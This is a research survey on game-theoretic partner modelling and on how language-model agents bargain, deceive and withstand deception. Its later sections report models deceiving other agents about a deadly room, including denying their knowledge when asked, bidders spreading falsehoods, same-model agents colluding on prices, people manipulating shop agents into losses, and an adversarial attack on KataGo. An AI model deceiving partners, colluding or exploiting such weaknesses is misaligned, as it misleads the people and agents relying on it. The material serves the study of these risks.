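*Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (Kadane and Larkey, 1982) applies the ordinary theory of rational choice to games. In that theory, a rational agent assigns probabilities to whatever it is uncertain about and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. Another player's next move is one of those uncertainties, so the agent should estimate it as well as it can and choose the best reply to that estimate.

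The estimate need not be an equilibrium for this argument to hold. As Levi (1997) explains in *Prediction, deliberation, and correlated equilibrium*, Kadane and Larkey treated the other players' rationality, goals and beliefs as matters of fact, to be judged from evidence. Rationality does not require a player to believe that its opponents are rational, so a game between rational players could end without a Nash equilibrium.

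*Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) describes a modern version of this approach. The analyst takes one player's side and works through the opponent's problem, putting probabilities on everything she doesn't know about it. This includes the opponent's payoffs, his beliefs and how he makes decisions. He might look for an equilibrium, follow a rule of thumb, or try to outguess her.

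Their example is a sealed-bid auction in which Daphne and Apollo both want a rare book. If the book is worth $x_0$ to Daphne and she thinks a bid of $x$ would win with probability $F(x)$, she should choose $x$ to maximise

$$(x_0-x)\,F(x).$$

Suppose the book is worth $175 to her. She thinks it is worth between $140 and $200 to Apollo, most likely $170, with the probability falling steadily to zero at either end. She expects him to bid 90% of his value. Her best bid is then about $156. The paper gives $161.67, but that bid would lower her average profit from about $11.50 to $10.30. If Apollo in fact bids only 75% of his value, her $156 bid is sure to win and she still makes about $19, though she could have averaged $32 by bidding $138.

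Ganzfried and Sun give two further reasons to think the approach is practical. First, an agent that is unsure which of many strategies its opponent is using needs only their probability-weighted average to find its best reply in the next round. Second, small errors in that average have little effect. If every probability is off by less than $\delta$, the expected payoff of any reply changes by less than $MN\delta$, where $M$ is the size of the largest payoff and $N$ is the number of actions. In rock-paper-scissors, errors below two percentage points change the expected payoff by less than 0.06. Large errors are still dangerous, and an opponent can deliberately cause one by switching strategy.

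### Harsanyi's reply

Harsanyi replied in the same journal issue with a comment also titled *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982). He objected that Kadane and Larkey discard important information: that the players are rational and expect one another to be rational. On this view, an agent can't pick a belief about how a rational partner will behave without explaining why a rational partner would behave that way.

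Suppose an agent believes that a rational opponent will play rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If the opponent knows this, it expects the agent to play paper and so plays scissors, which makes the agent's belief wrong. When each player knows what the other expects, their expectations can only be correct if both expect rock, paper and scissors to be played at random, each a third of the time.

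However, this reasoning requires players to know each other's expectations as well as be rational. In rock-paper-scissors, each move is the best reply to one of the others, so a rational player could choose any of them, depending on what it expects its opponent to play. Strangers rarely know each other's expectations. Banks and colleagues add that people often don't play as game theory prescribes, and that they seldom reason more than two steps ahead about one another except in highly structured games such as chess.

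Harsanyi also claimed, more modestly, that game theory can help an agent form reasonable expectations even about players who aren't fully rational. Kadane and Larkey's position is compatible with this. Ganzfried and Sandholm's poker program, for example, started with a model of its opponent as playing roughly in equilibrium, and updated the model as it observed the opponent's play. An agent that does this uses equilibrium as a first guess about its partner, which is different from playing an equilibrium strategy itself.

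### When prediction and best response conflict

Repeated play should give an agent evidence about its partner. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied players who all start with beliefs compatible with the strategies the others actually use, update them by Bayes' rule, and always best-respond. They proved that in the long run these players predict one another accurately and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Under these conditions, responding to a model would eventually lead to equilibrium play too.

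Each player only needs to give the others' true strategies a positive probability, however small. This condition is called a *grain of truth*. As in the theory of reputation, giving the true strategy even a 1% chance limits how many times a partner who doesn't randomise can surprise the agent.

The condition is much harder to meet than it looks. Suppose two players of matching pennies each believe that the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability. A player who has seen six heads and four tails will always play the best response to heads until tails outnumber heads. Both players are in effect using fictitious play, so neither has the fixed probability that the other assumes, and each wrongly thinks it is the more sophisticated player.

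Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that in many repeated games, if both players optimise and their beliefs are diverse enough, each will choose a strategy that the other was certain it would not use. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, extended the result to players who only come close to optimising.

The proof pairs every strategy the agent might follow with an "evil twin", a partner strategy that would make the agent want to abandon its own once it had learned to predict the partner. If the agent considers the twin possible and can learn to predict it, the agent's original strategy can't be its best one. So a set of strategies that includes the twins and is still narrow enough to learn leaves out the best replies. The players can avoid this problem only if their beliefs already contain some of the coordination that learning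 was supposed to produce.

In *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, Norman (2022) objects that many evil twins also hurt themselves. In the café game, the evil twin of an agent that always goes to the river café is a friend who always goes to the other one. No friend who wanted to meet the agent and could predict its choice would keep doing that. Norman therefore requires only that players can learn the play that optimising partners would produce. Under this weaker requirement, Bayesian learners can reach equilibrium in many coordination games. For example, two friends who have settled on the river café each play a fixed strategy, and each correctly believes that the other does. The difficulty remains in games such as matching pennies, where every equilibrium requires randomising and an evil twin profits from its behaviour.

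Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reach a related conclusion without assuming anything about how the players learn. In their example, two people play matching pennies for prizes such as ice cream and milkshakes, and neither knows how much the other likes each prize. A wins if the coins match. Suppose A predicts that B will show tails, and so shows tails. If B predicts well too, B foresees this and shows heads, which makes A's prediction wrong.

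Both players can predict well only if at least one of them randomises. A strictly rational player randomises only when both options have exactly the same expected payoff, given its prediction. If B thinks A will show heads with probability 0.127, B will randomise only if its payoffs make the two options equally good at exactly that probability. B can have made only finitely many different predictions by any given round, but its payoffs could take any value in a continuous range, so the probability that they exactly fit one of those predictions is zero.

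That argument covers players who think one round ahead. Foster and Young's theorem extends it to players with any degree of patience, any beliefs and any learning rule based on observed actions. The theorem applies to two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium uses every action. Each payoff is changed slightly at random, and each player learns only the changes to its own payoffs. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles close to equilibrium.

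The theorem concerns both players' predictions at once, so it doesn't rule out an agent predicting a partner simpler than itself. It also relies on exact optimisation, and a player willing to accept a tiny loss could go on randomising. An agent that fails to predict its partner may still lose little. It can randomise evenly in matching pennies and get almost the game's full value, and even the long-run frequencies of two players using fictitious play approach the equilibrium odds. The theorems do undermine one defence of the model-based default, that a careful learner will end up with an accurate model of any partner, because the learner may never accurately model an opponent of equal ability and opposed interests.

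### Different standards for different partners

Rob Powers and Yoav Shoham suggested judging a learning agent by several criteria, according to whom it meets. Chakraborty and Stone (2010), in *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning*, summarise them:

- *Targeted optimality*: against a chosen class of partners, the agent learns to do about as well as a best response.
- *Compatibility*: with a copy of itself, it earns nearly as much as in a Nash equilibrium that no other outcome improves on for both players.
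- *Safety*: against everyone else, it earns about its safety value or more.

The agent thus responds to its model of a partner when it has good reason to expect the model to work, and otherwise uses a strategy with a guarantee. Conitzer and Sandholm's AWESOME, for instance, learns a best response to partners with fixed strategies and reaches equilibrium with copies of itself, but has no guarantee against partners whose strategies keep changing.

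Chakraborty and Stone's algorithm, CMLeS, targets partners who respond to the last few rounds by a fixed rule. It keeps a separate model for each possible length of memory, up to a limit set by the designer, and chooses the shortest memory that predicts as well as any longer one. Against an opponent who repeats paper, rock, scissors, a model without memory assigns equal odds to each move, while a model that remembers one round predicts every move. Remembering two rounds doesn't improve the predictions, so the algorithm chooses one and learns to win each round. If no length fits, it plays its maximin strategy. When it plays with copies of itself, it converges to a Nash equilibrium, which is a weaker requirement than compatibility because the equilibrium may be poor for both players.

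Longer memories need far more data. To identify a memory of $K$ rounds, the proof calls for every possible history of that length to occur about

$$\frac{8}{\psi^2}\ln\frac{4}{\rho}$$

times, where $\psi$ measures how badly the next shorter model must err and $\rho$ is a small chance of a mistaken comparison. With $\psi$ at 0.25 and $\rho$ at 1%, this is about 770 times. One round of rock-paper-scissors has nine possible outcomes, so the agent needs at least 6,900 rounds for a memory of one, 62,000 for two and 560,000 for three. These are the numbers the proof requires, and the algorithm may often succeed sooner.

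The target class also leaves out partners who never forgive. CMLeS has no guarantee against an opponent who knows exactly how it makes decisions and can plan to fool it.

### What happened in play

The strongest evidence for playing an equilibrium by default comes from poker. In January 2017, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Libratus played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against four leading professionals and won an average of 0.147 big blinds a hand. Libratus approximated an equilibrium and did not try to exploit its opponents' habits. The professionals compared notes each evening to look for weaknesses, and overnight the program improved its play against bet sizes it had handled poorly.

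Near-equilibrium methods have also worked in settings with few theoretical guarantees. Ganzfried and Sun mention a program that played three-player limit hold'em well without any guarantee, and in 2019 Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker. The lack of a guarantee may have mattered so little because poker gives players few opportunities to help one another. It would be risky to expect the same success in negotiation.

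These victories don't show how close the programs were to equilibrium. In two-player limit hold'em, Michael Bowling and colleagues computed a strategy in 2015 that would lose less than a thousandth of a big blind a hand even to a perfect opponent. In the no-limit game, where nobody can compute the perfect reply, Viliam Lisý and Bowling tested several leading competition programs in 2017 with a simple method of exploiting them. The programs lost more than they would have by folding every hand, because of weaknesses that human opponents and rival programs had not found.

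Rock-paper-scissors tournaments favour prediction. In McCracken and Bowling's experiment, the randomiser placed only 20th out of 25. Dan Egnor's Iocaine Powder, which won the first international competition in 1999, starts by predicting the opponent's next move. If the prediction is rock, the program can play paper. It can also assume that the opponent expects paper and will play scissors, and so play rock, or assume that the opponent expects rock and will play paper, and so play scissors. The next step leads back to paper, so the program compares only these three replies and chooses the one that would have done best so far. It applies the same reasoning to the opponent's possible predictions of its own moves, and can switch to random play when it is losing.

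Tournament programs are ranked by how much they win against the whole field, and most fields contain predictable entries. An agent that meets only the strongest predictors would have little to gain by modelling them. The poker and rock-paper-scissors results therefore apply to different situations. Libratus faced a few experts who had time to study it, while the tournament programs faced many opponents of mixed quality who could learn about them only during the match.

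A program that only resembles an equilibrium player can be exploited, as happened in Go. Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so an exact equilibrium strategy would guarantee the value of the game. The program KataGo became superhuman by playing against itself, which pushes a program towards equilibrium but may not get it there. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat the attacker. It usually won by letting KataGo build a circular group of stones and then capturing the group, because KataGo didn't detect the danger until too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned this method and won 14 out of 15 games without a computer's help.

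A fixed strategy with a flaw is exploitable as it stands, so the attacker did not have to teach KataGo anything. In 2024 Tom Tseng, Gleave and colleagues tested versions of KataGo trained on examples of the attack, a version put through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a program with a different kind of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker, which won roughly eight to nine games in ten, mostly with variations on the same trick.

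### Conditions that favour each default

Playing an equilibrium is the better default in a two-player zero-sum game if the agent can compute a close approximation and measure its exploitability. The agent then gives up only the extra gains it might have made against weak opponents, and it can still pursue some of them while limiting its possible losses. If nobody can measure the worst case, as in Go, years of victories are weak evidence that the agent is safe against an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

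In mixed-motive games, the agent has a stronger reason to start from a model. It usually needs one to know which equilibrium the partner expects, and an equilibrium strategy may guarantee less than the safety value. The agent can still use equilibrium as a first guess about how a competent partner will play, and separately use the safety value to check how much it is willing to risk. The model matters even more between teammates, because they need to settle on the same equilibrium.

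A longer match usually favours using the model, since the agent has more time to benefit from a correct one and to abandon a wrong one. In the first rock-paper-scissors example, playing paper in a single round has a positive expected gain only if the chance of meeting an opponent who always plays scissors is below 20%. If the match lasts 100 rounds, the agent can play paper throughout unless it loses all of the first ten, in which case it goes back to randomising evenly. If its model is right, the agent is very unlikely to lose all ten and expects to gain about 25 points. If the opponent always plays scissors, the agent loses 10. This strategy therefore has a positive expected gain as long as the chance of meeting that opponent is below 71%. The calculation assumes equal stakes throughout and an opponent who plays scissors from the start. If the opponent instead waits for a high-stakes round,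 the length of the match doesn't matter.

Even a long record gives little reason to trust the model if it comes from other partners, leaves out the situations that matter, or doesn't show the moves that would distinguish one type of partner from another. An agent with such data does better to start near its safe strategy and weight each part of the model by the data supporting it, as the data-biased response does.

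The partner's access to the agent can matter more than the length of the interaction or the amount of data. A partner who sees only a few moves has little chance to plan a deception, so an agent in a varied population can usually respond to its model without much risk. A partner who knows the learning rule, or can practise against a copy of the agent, can prepare a misleading history before the first round. The same access exposes any weakness in a fixed strategy, as KataGo's attackers showed. An agent that expects such a partner therefore needs a measured limit on its loss, whether it plays an equilibrium or responds to its model by default.

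## How well do language-model agents use partner models and withstand deception?

The methods described so far give the agent an explicit partner model, and many also calculate a limit on its losses. An agent built on a large language model usually has neither. It reads the rules and the record of play as text and writes its next move, so any model of its partner exists only in its written reasoning or in the network's internal activity. Because there is no proven limit on its losses, the evidence about how it deals with partners comes from experiments.

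### Knowing what a partner wants

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), two copies of the model Qwen3-235B bargained over a car. The contract had ten terms, such as price, delivery date and warranty, and each side had private weights on them. In some trials, the prompt gave one or both sides a ranked list of what the other wanted. The table shows average scores on a scale where 0 is the walk-away point and 1 is a side's ideal contract. Each row covers 100 trials.

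| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Trials without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the buyer benefited. Standard errors were about 0.02, so the seller's loss could be chance, but the sellers clearly gained nothing from the information. The agents hadn't ignored it, since by the middle of a negotiation, more than 70% of the priorities that informed buyers attributed to the seller in their written reasoning were correct. This mostly tests reading, because the prompt had listed those priorities. Agents without the list had to infer the other side's priorities from its offers, and did so less accurately, though better than chance.

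The agents failed to ask for anything in return for their concessions. A seller who knows that the buyer wants a luxury interior can offer it for a higher price. But when the seller agents gave up their own preferred interior or car model, the final price differed by less than $1,000 from deals in which the buyer had given way. The price depended far more on the first figure named than on how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to write down a concession and a matching demand before each offer. Among informed agents, this raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20% and made the deals no more efficient.

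Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for the same gap in models' internal activity. They trained linear probes, simple statistical models that estimate a quantity from that activity, on Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In one set of games, the model repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent with fixed odds. The probe estimated those odds more accurately than the model did when asked. Playing the best response to the probe's estimate would have increased the model's payoff in about 95% of games. Llama earned only 34% of the possible improvement over random play, and using the probe's estimate would have earned it almost all the rest.

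In these games, a predictor trained on the record of moves alone did nearly as well as the probe, so fictitious play would probably have beaten all three models. The models did badly partly because they favoured whichever action was labelled "A", a bias unrelated to the opponent. The prompt also asked for only the letter of the chosen action, so the models could not reason in writing. In a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between belief and action largely disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

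A program can also do the missing step for the model. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts fictitious play to negotiation in words. A second language model reads the record of earlier negotiations and learns to imitate the opponent. Before each move, the agent drafts five messages based on different strategies, simulates the rest of the negotiation against the imitation for each one, and sends the message with the best simulated result.

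Without this help, Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly failed to improve over 20 negotiations with the same partner, even though it could read the full record. Liu and his co-authors also tested the method with Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3, each in four roles. The method raised the agent's reward in all 12 cases and beat every alternative in 11, though for Claude its lead over the next-best method was within the margin of error. Extra thinking time alone made the results worse in four of eight cases.

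The theory behind the method guarantees only low external regret, so a patient partner might still manipulate the agent in bargaining. The imitation is also deliberately optimistic, in that it tends towards responses that favour the agent when the opponent's response is uncertain. This encourages the agent to try new offers, but a partner who knew about this optimism might be able to exploit it.

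In *TradeWar*, Kong, Yang and Hou (2026) built an agent that keeps a short profile of each partner's trustworthiness, predictability and willingness to concede. In a simulated trade game between six countries, its score rose from 58.2 to 73.2 over 20 episodes, compared with 65.2 for a version that carried nothing over between episodes. That version also lacked the agent's other lessons from earlier episodes, so the comparison doesn't show how much the profiles contributed.

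### Feigning a type and hiding a fact

Language-model agents sometimes imitate another type without being told to. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied a buyer and a seller negotiating a quantity and a payment. The buyer knows whether it can expect to sell about 80 units or about 40, and the seller considers the two equally likely. A high-demand buyer has a reason to pass as low-demand, because a seller who knows demand is high will ask for more.

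The researchers classified each turn by the strategy in the agent's reasoning. On average, high-demand buyers imitated low-demand buyers in 13.8% of their turns in a negotiation, while low-demand buyers imitated high-demand buyers in only 1.3%. The direction of this difference fits the theory. In equilibrium, however, imitation should be most common when the buyer is impatient, and these buyers imitated least then. They seem to have recognised that hiding high demand can be profitable without working out when it is.

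The sellers did little to uncover the buyer's type. A seller who moves first can design an offer that high-demand buyers will accept and low-demand buyers will refuse. These sellers' opening offers instead averaged about 60 units, halfway between the two types. Negotiations averaged 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium.

An agent can also feign a type by pretending to be patient. Both agents' prompts included how heavily each side discounted later rounds. Buyers kept 71% of the joint profit when they were the more patient side and 40% when the seller was. Liang and Xu point out that the discounting in the prompt need not match the firm's actual discounting. A firm could therefore gain by making its agent act more patient than the firm is, although the other agent in these experiments had no reason to doubt the number it was given.

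Bargaining results also differed by developer across the nine models. When two copies of a Qwen model bargained, the buyer kept 70% of the profit on average, compared with 50% for Google's models and 40% for OpenAI's. Some of the seller generosity that Cosentino and his co-authors found may therefore be a trait of Qwen, although they repeated their experiments with DeepSeek-R1.

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) measures how often an agent misleads others about a fact that only it knows. Four agents choose among four rooms. Three contain food, and an agent that enters the fourth, the "death room", loses a point. An agent alone in a food room earns 2 points, two who share earn 1 each, and three or more earn nothing. The prompt tells one agent which room is the death room, and the others don't know that anyone has this information. If all four avoid the death room, at least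 two must share, so the informed agent can gain when someone else enters it.

Eight models each played the informed agent in 49 games. A game counted as deceptive if the agent neither shared its information nor used it to help the others, so staying silent could count as deception. By this measure, the models deceived in 73% of games, ranging from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. A developer's more capable models weren't more honest than its less capable ones.

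The broad definition covers very different behaviour. Opus 5 proposed the death room to another agent in 90% of its games and Fable 5 in 82%, while Grok 4.6 mostly kept quiet or endorsed a plan that sent someone else there. The researchers classified only one of the 392 games as containing a false statement about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge. Deceiving brought little benefit. The informed agent had a food room to itself in 91% of games, and that share varied little with how honest it had been.

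In another version, the prompt told every agent that one of them knew the location of the death room. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, for example from 90% to 0% in GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% in Opus 5, but stayed high in Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. The number of games with outright false statements rose from one to 42. In 39 of these, the informed agent denied having the information when asked. Casey and colleagues suggest that direct questions force an agent to choose between honesty and lying, whereas before it could stay silent. Telling the informed agent that the room was permanently fatal substantially changed the behavior of only Opus 5, which still deceived in 76% of games.

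Competition might make deception more common if agents learn that it helps them win. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evolving Deception*, using 50 scenarios where two bidders compete for a contract, each with private information about its own abilities. After a session, a bidder reflects on it and rewrites its own instructions. The table gives the range across six models when the prompt didn't mention deception.

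| Measure | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 2–10% | 20–48% |
| Sessions with at least one falsehood | 84–94% | 90–98% |
| Turns containing deception | 36–64% | 48–78% |
| False claims per session | 3.0–3.6 | 3.4–3.9 |

Deception was already almost universal before the bidders revised their instructions, so the revision mainly made it appear in more turns. The win rate rose much more than the number of false claims, and better salesmanship could explain part of the increase in wins. Each bidder revised its instructions only once, which is too little to show the effects of repeated competition.

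Ying and colleagues conclude that deceptive strategies transfer better to new scenarios than honest ones, but bidders using their honest strategies still made false claims. When the researchers steered the revision towards honesty, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 after unguided revision, though in fewer turns. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well a truthful bidder would do. The client, played by GPT-4o, also had to choose based only on the bidders' statements, which it couldn't check.

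### Deciding whom to believe

Agents that resist deception also need to accept true information, and the uninformed agents in *Four Bridges* were bad at accepting it. At least one of them entered the death room in 94% of games, and this fell only to 81% when the informed agent named the room. Luring others did no more visible damage than keeping quiet, probably because when four agents spread out over four rooms, one of them will usually enter the death room anyway.

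About half of the agents who received an honest warning openly doubted it. Of these, 44% entered the death room, compared with 21% of the others. The researchers checked whether the doubters were defending a plan that had already assigned them that room, but few agents had such a plan, and those who did doubted less than the rest. Opus 5 and Fable 5, which deceived in every game where they were the informed agent, were among the most sceptical when they received warnings.

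The doubt was understandable, since an agent that wants a food room to itself can gain by calling it deadly. But in the original version, the agents had no reason to think a warning could be based on knowledge, and an uninformed agent entered the room in 88% of the games in which the informed agent was honest. When the agents were told that one of them knew what was in the room, this happened in only one of 229 such games.

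How an agent words its warning may also matter. Casey and her colleagues changed a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, in two ways and had it play the informed agent with three copies of Gemma 4. *Steering* adds a direction associated with honesty to the network's internal activity while it runs. *Adversarial training* trains the network to stay honest when its inputs push it towards dishonesty.

| Informed agent | Deceptive games | Games in which another agent entered the death room | Games in which the informed agent had a food room to itself |
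|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 86% | 92% | 80% |
| Strongest steering | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| Adversarial training | 6% | 22% | 37% |

Both methods made the agent honest, but listeners believed the steered version more. Its warnings were longer, and only 4% of listeners questioned them, while 37% questioned the trained version's short warnings. If longer warnings are more convincing regardless of their truth, a deceiver can also use them to be believed. Honesty also hurt the informed agent more here than in the main experiment, because listeners acted on what it told them and took the safe rooms.

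*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* found that one saboteur did little harm to its team in two exercises, where teams ranked survival equipment for a crash on the moon or a fire at sea. The saboteur was shown the worst possible ranking and told to ruin the result. The other members were small, older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and none had special knowledge.

Under the paper's standard procedure, four members discuss for four rounds and then decide by majority. The majority rule protects a team from one bad vote even if discussion doesn't. The worst possible ranking is also easy to recognise as bad. A saboteur who supported sensible choices and opposed only one important item would be harder to outvote. But majority rule lowers a team's score when one member knows best. On five standard AI benchmarks, the teams scored 6% to 41% below what they would have achieved by always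 following the member with the best answer.

An agent can also defend itself by misleading an attacker. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Along*, gave one language model private facts about an employee, such as her department and team, and had another try to extract them. The attacker already knew some of the facts, and the defender didn't know which. If the attacker caught the defender refusing or contradicting a known fact, it lost trust and eventually left. The defender succeeded only if the attacker left satisfied with a false answer and had learned no new true facts.

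In scenarios where the attacker had prior knowledge, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 34% of the time, GPT-5.4 27% and the much smaller Qwen3-14B 13%, even though the prompt told them to reason about the attacker's beliefs. Xiao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B by rewarding it only for working out what the attacker knew, and its success rate rose to 41%. Adding a reward for fooling the attacker brought it to about 42%. Training with only the reward for fooling also made the model better at working out what the attacker knew. The car sellers gained nothing from accurate information in their prompt, so how an agent acquires its partner model may matter as much as how accurate that model is.

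These results also show how easily a language model can accept a false answer. The attackers were designed to be suspicious and had facts to check answers against, but they could still accept a false answer if it was consistent with all the information they had.

### What short games leave out

The prompts in these experiments gave the agents much of their motive to deceive. *Four Bridges* told every agent to maximise its score and told the informed one that its knowledge was secret. The bidders' only goal was to win the contract, and the saboteur and the defender had instructions to mislead. The rates describe behaviour under those prompts, so they could be too high or too low for other settings. Casey and her colleagues note that a model may take deception less seriously in a game, but may also behave better than usual if it suspects a test.

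Most of the encounters were also brief. A game of *Four Bridges* has a 35-second discussion and a 35-second vote, and the client in the bidding experiment awards the contract at the end of a single session. Neither design lets a partner build trust over many dealings and then exploit it. Liu and his co-authors' 20 negotiations come closer, but the stakes stayed roughly the same throughout, so a mimic that waits for one high-stakes round had no chance to appear. Casey and her colleagues cite other work from 2026 on deception in repeated games and long simulations.

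Sobotka and his co-authors' results suggest that language models may have trouble modelling a partner over a long relationship. The models' internal beliefs about the opponent's type changed by about the right amount after each move in the early rounds, but by too little later. By the tenth round, the correlation between their updates and those prescribed by Bayes' rule had fallen to less than half its initial value. The probes also recovered the opponent's first and most recent moves from Llama much more easily than those in between.

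Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start, cheating in the middle and cooperating again near the end. The opponents in their repeated games played fixed strategies, so they could not try this. Also, recovering a move from the network's activity doesn't show that the move affects the network's decisions.

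## What changes when adaptive agents are deployed among strategic AI systems?

In most laboratory games, an agent meets one partner, and anything the partner learns about the agent is useful only for the rest of that match. A deployed agent is usually one of many copies that share a policy, the rule for turning observations into moves. A partner who finds a weakness in one copy can therefore use it against all of them.

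### Agents that already trade

By late 2026, companies were letting such agents spend money. OpenAI's Dots, personal agents launched in September, all ran on one model, GPT-6 Astra, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). In November, OpenAI added a wallet that lets Dots complete purchases, at first for a limited number of American subscribers (Slashdot, *ChatGPT's New Wallet Lets AI Agents Shop For You*, 2026). Mastercard has announced that agents will be able to buy services for businesses, such as advertising for a coffee shop, and Visa is adapting its payment tokens for agents' purchases (Fortune, 2026).

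Bargaining between agents is at an earlier stage. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Walmart negotiates with suppliers automatically. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic was asking law firms how to represent a client without crushing the other side, before it sent its own agents to bargain for users.

The most detailed public trial is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). For a week in December 2025, agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees, who could not intervene once trading began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel markets, Anthropic randomly assigned each person a stronger or a weaker Claude model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer; the median price was $12. People rated both models' deals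 almost equally fair, so those with the weaker agent had not noticed their disadvantage.

Anthropic did not report any agent tricking another for gain, though one agent claimed to have been busy moving house, which Anthropic attributes to the model playing a human. The traders were colleagues with $100 each, and Anthropic notes that it had not made the market especially adversarial. The result is therefore weak evidence of how agents would behave when a company's profits depend on them.

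In the clearest live cases, people manipulated AI agents. Employees goaded the shopkeeping agent in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Journalists at The Wall Street Journal talked another agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). These tactics didn't require a human, so another AI agent could presumably try them thousands of times.

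### One weakness, many copies

Suppose a seller is looking for a trick, such as a particular sequence of offers, that makes a buying agent pay $3 more than it otherwise would. Each attempt is a short negotiation under a new name and costs the seller $5. One attempt in 1,000 succeeds, so the search costs about $5,000 on average.

| Deals in which the seller can use the trick | Search cost per deal | Net gain |
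|---|---|---|
| 20 (one regular customer) | $250 | −$4,940 |
| 1,667 | $3 | about 0 |
| 100,000 (one deal with each copy) | $0.05 | $295,000 |

When many customers use copies of the same agent, a seller can search once for a way to overcharge them and use it on every copy. This can justify a $5,000 search that would not be worthwhile for overcharging a single customer by $60. The seller can also make the search cheaper by opening an account with the same service and practising on its own copy. If an attempt then costs ten cents, the search costs about $100 and pays for itself after 34 deals.

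A shared policy also helps the defender, because the developer can pool evidence that no single user has. Suppose ordinary prices have a standard deviation of about $10. A buyer with 20 purchases can't distinguish a $3 overcharge from bad luck, since the average of 20 prices is uncertain by about $2.24. Pooling 400 deals with the same seller reduces that uncertainty to 50 cents, which makes the overcharge obvious. By then the seller has gained $1,200, much less than the search cost.

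But the developer has to know that the 400 deals involved the same seller. If the seller uses 400 names and its sales are 1% of all 40,000 deals, the overall average price rises by three cents, less than the ordinary uncertainty of five cents. Throwaway identities therefore make probing easier and also make the resulting price increase harder to detect.

Copies of the same model can harm one another without any attacker. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's experiments with groups of agents, reports that agents built on the same model made very similar decisions and crowded into the same choices. In a pricing experiment, they colluded through public signals without communicating directly.

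### What others can learn about the agent

An adaptive agent changes its offers according to a rule that stays the same until the developer updates it. In Project Deal, one agent asked $75 for a folding bicycle, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they split the difference at $65. If buying agents always opened at $55 for such a bicycle and then agreed to the midpoint, a seller who knew this could ask $95 and get $75, and each deal would still look like a reasonable compromise.

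The platform that hosts the deals can learn far more than any seller. It sees refused offers as well as accepted ones, and if it also runs the agents, it may hold their private instructions. Erdogan and colleagues give the example of a user who hopes to pay $500 but would go up to $1,000. The agent needs the higher figure to decide when to walk away, but a seller who learned it could ask for nearly $1,000.

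*When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) cites a field experiment that suggests what such knowledge is worth. Compared with the best single price, prices tailored to each customer raised expected profit by 19% and reduced customers' total benefit by 23%. More than 60% of customers nevertheless paid less, so they would have had no reason to complain.

A platform can also earn more from choices that are worse for its users. Meta plans to fund its consumer agent, Muse, by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). With a 2% cut, a platform would earn $2 when a user pays $100, $1.60 when the agent finds the same item for $80, and nothing when it advises against buying. This incentive is a reason to check whether the agent steers users toward spending more, but it isn't evidence that it does. Collina and colleagues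 want learning rules that are jointly non-manipulable whatever a marketplace owner's aims, because sellers may not know how the owner makes its profit.

### Why adapt at all?

An agent with a fixed routine gives sellers less to manipulate, but it also fails with partners who do things differently. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 language models on small mazes. Two copies of a model each saw half the map and had to agree on every step. Nearly all the models did worse in these pairs than alone. In one failure, an agent gave positions as row then column while its partner read them as column then row. A fixed message format would prevent that mistake, but Davidson and colleagues argue that nobody can write a format for every situation or force other companies' agents to use it.

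Those models are now old, but the difficulty remains. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) found that agents work well together when one treats another as a tool, but struggle when they have to treat each other as peers with their own goals.

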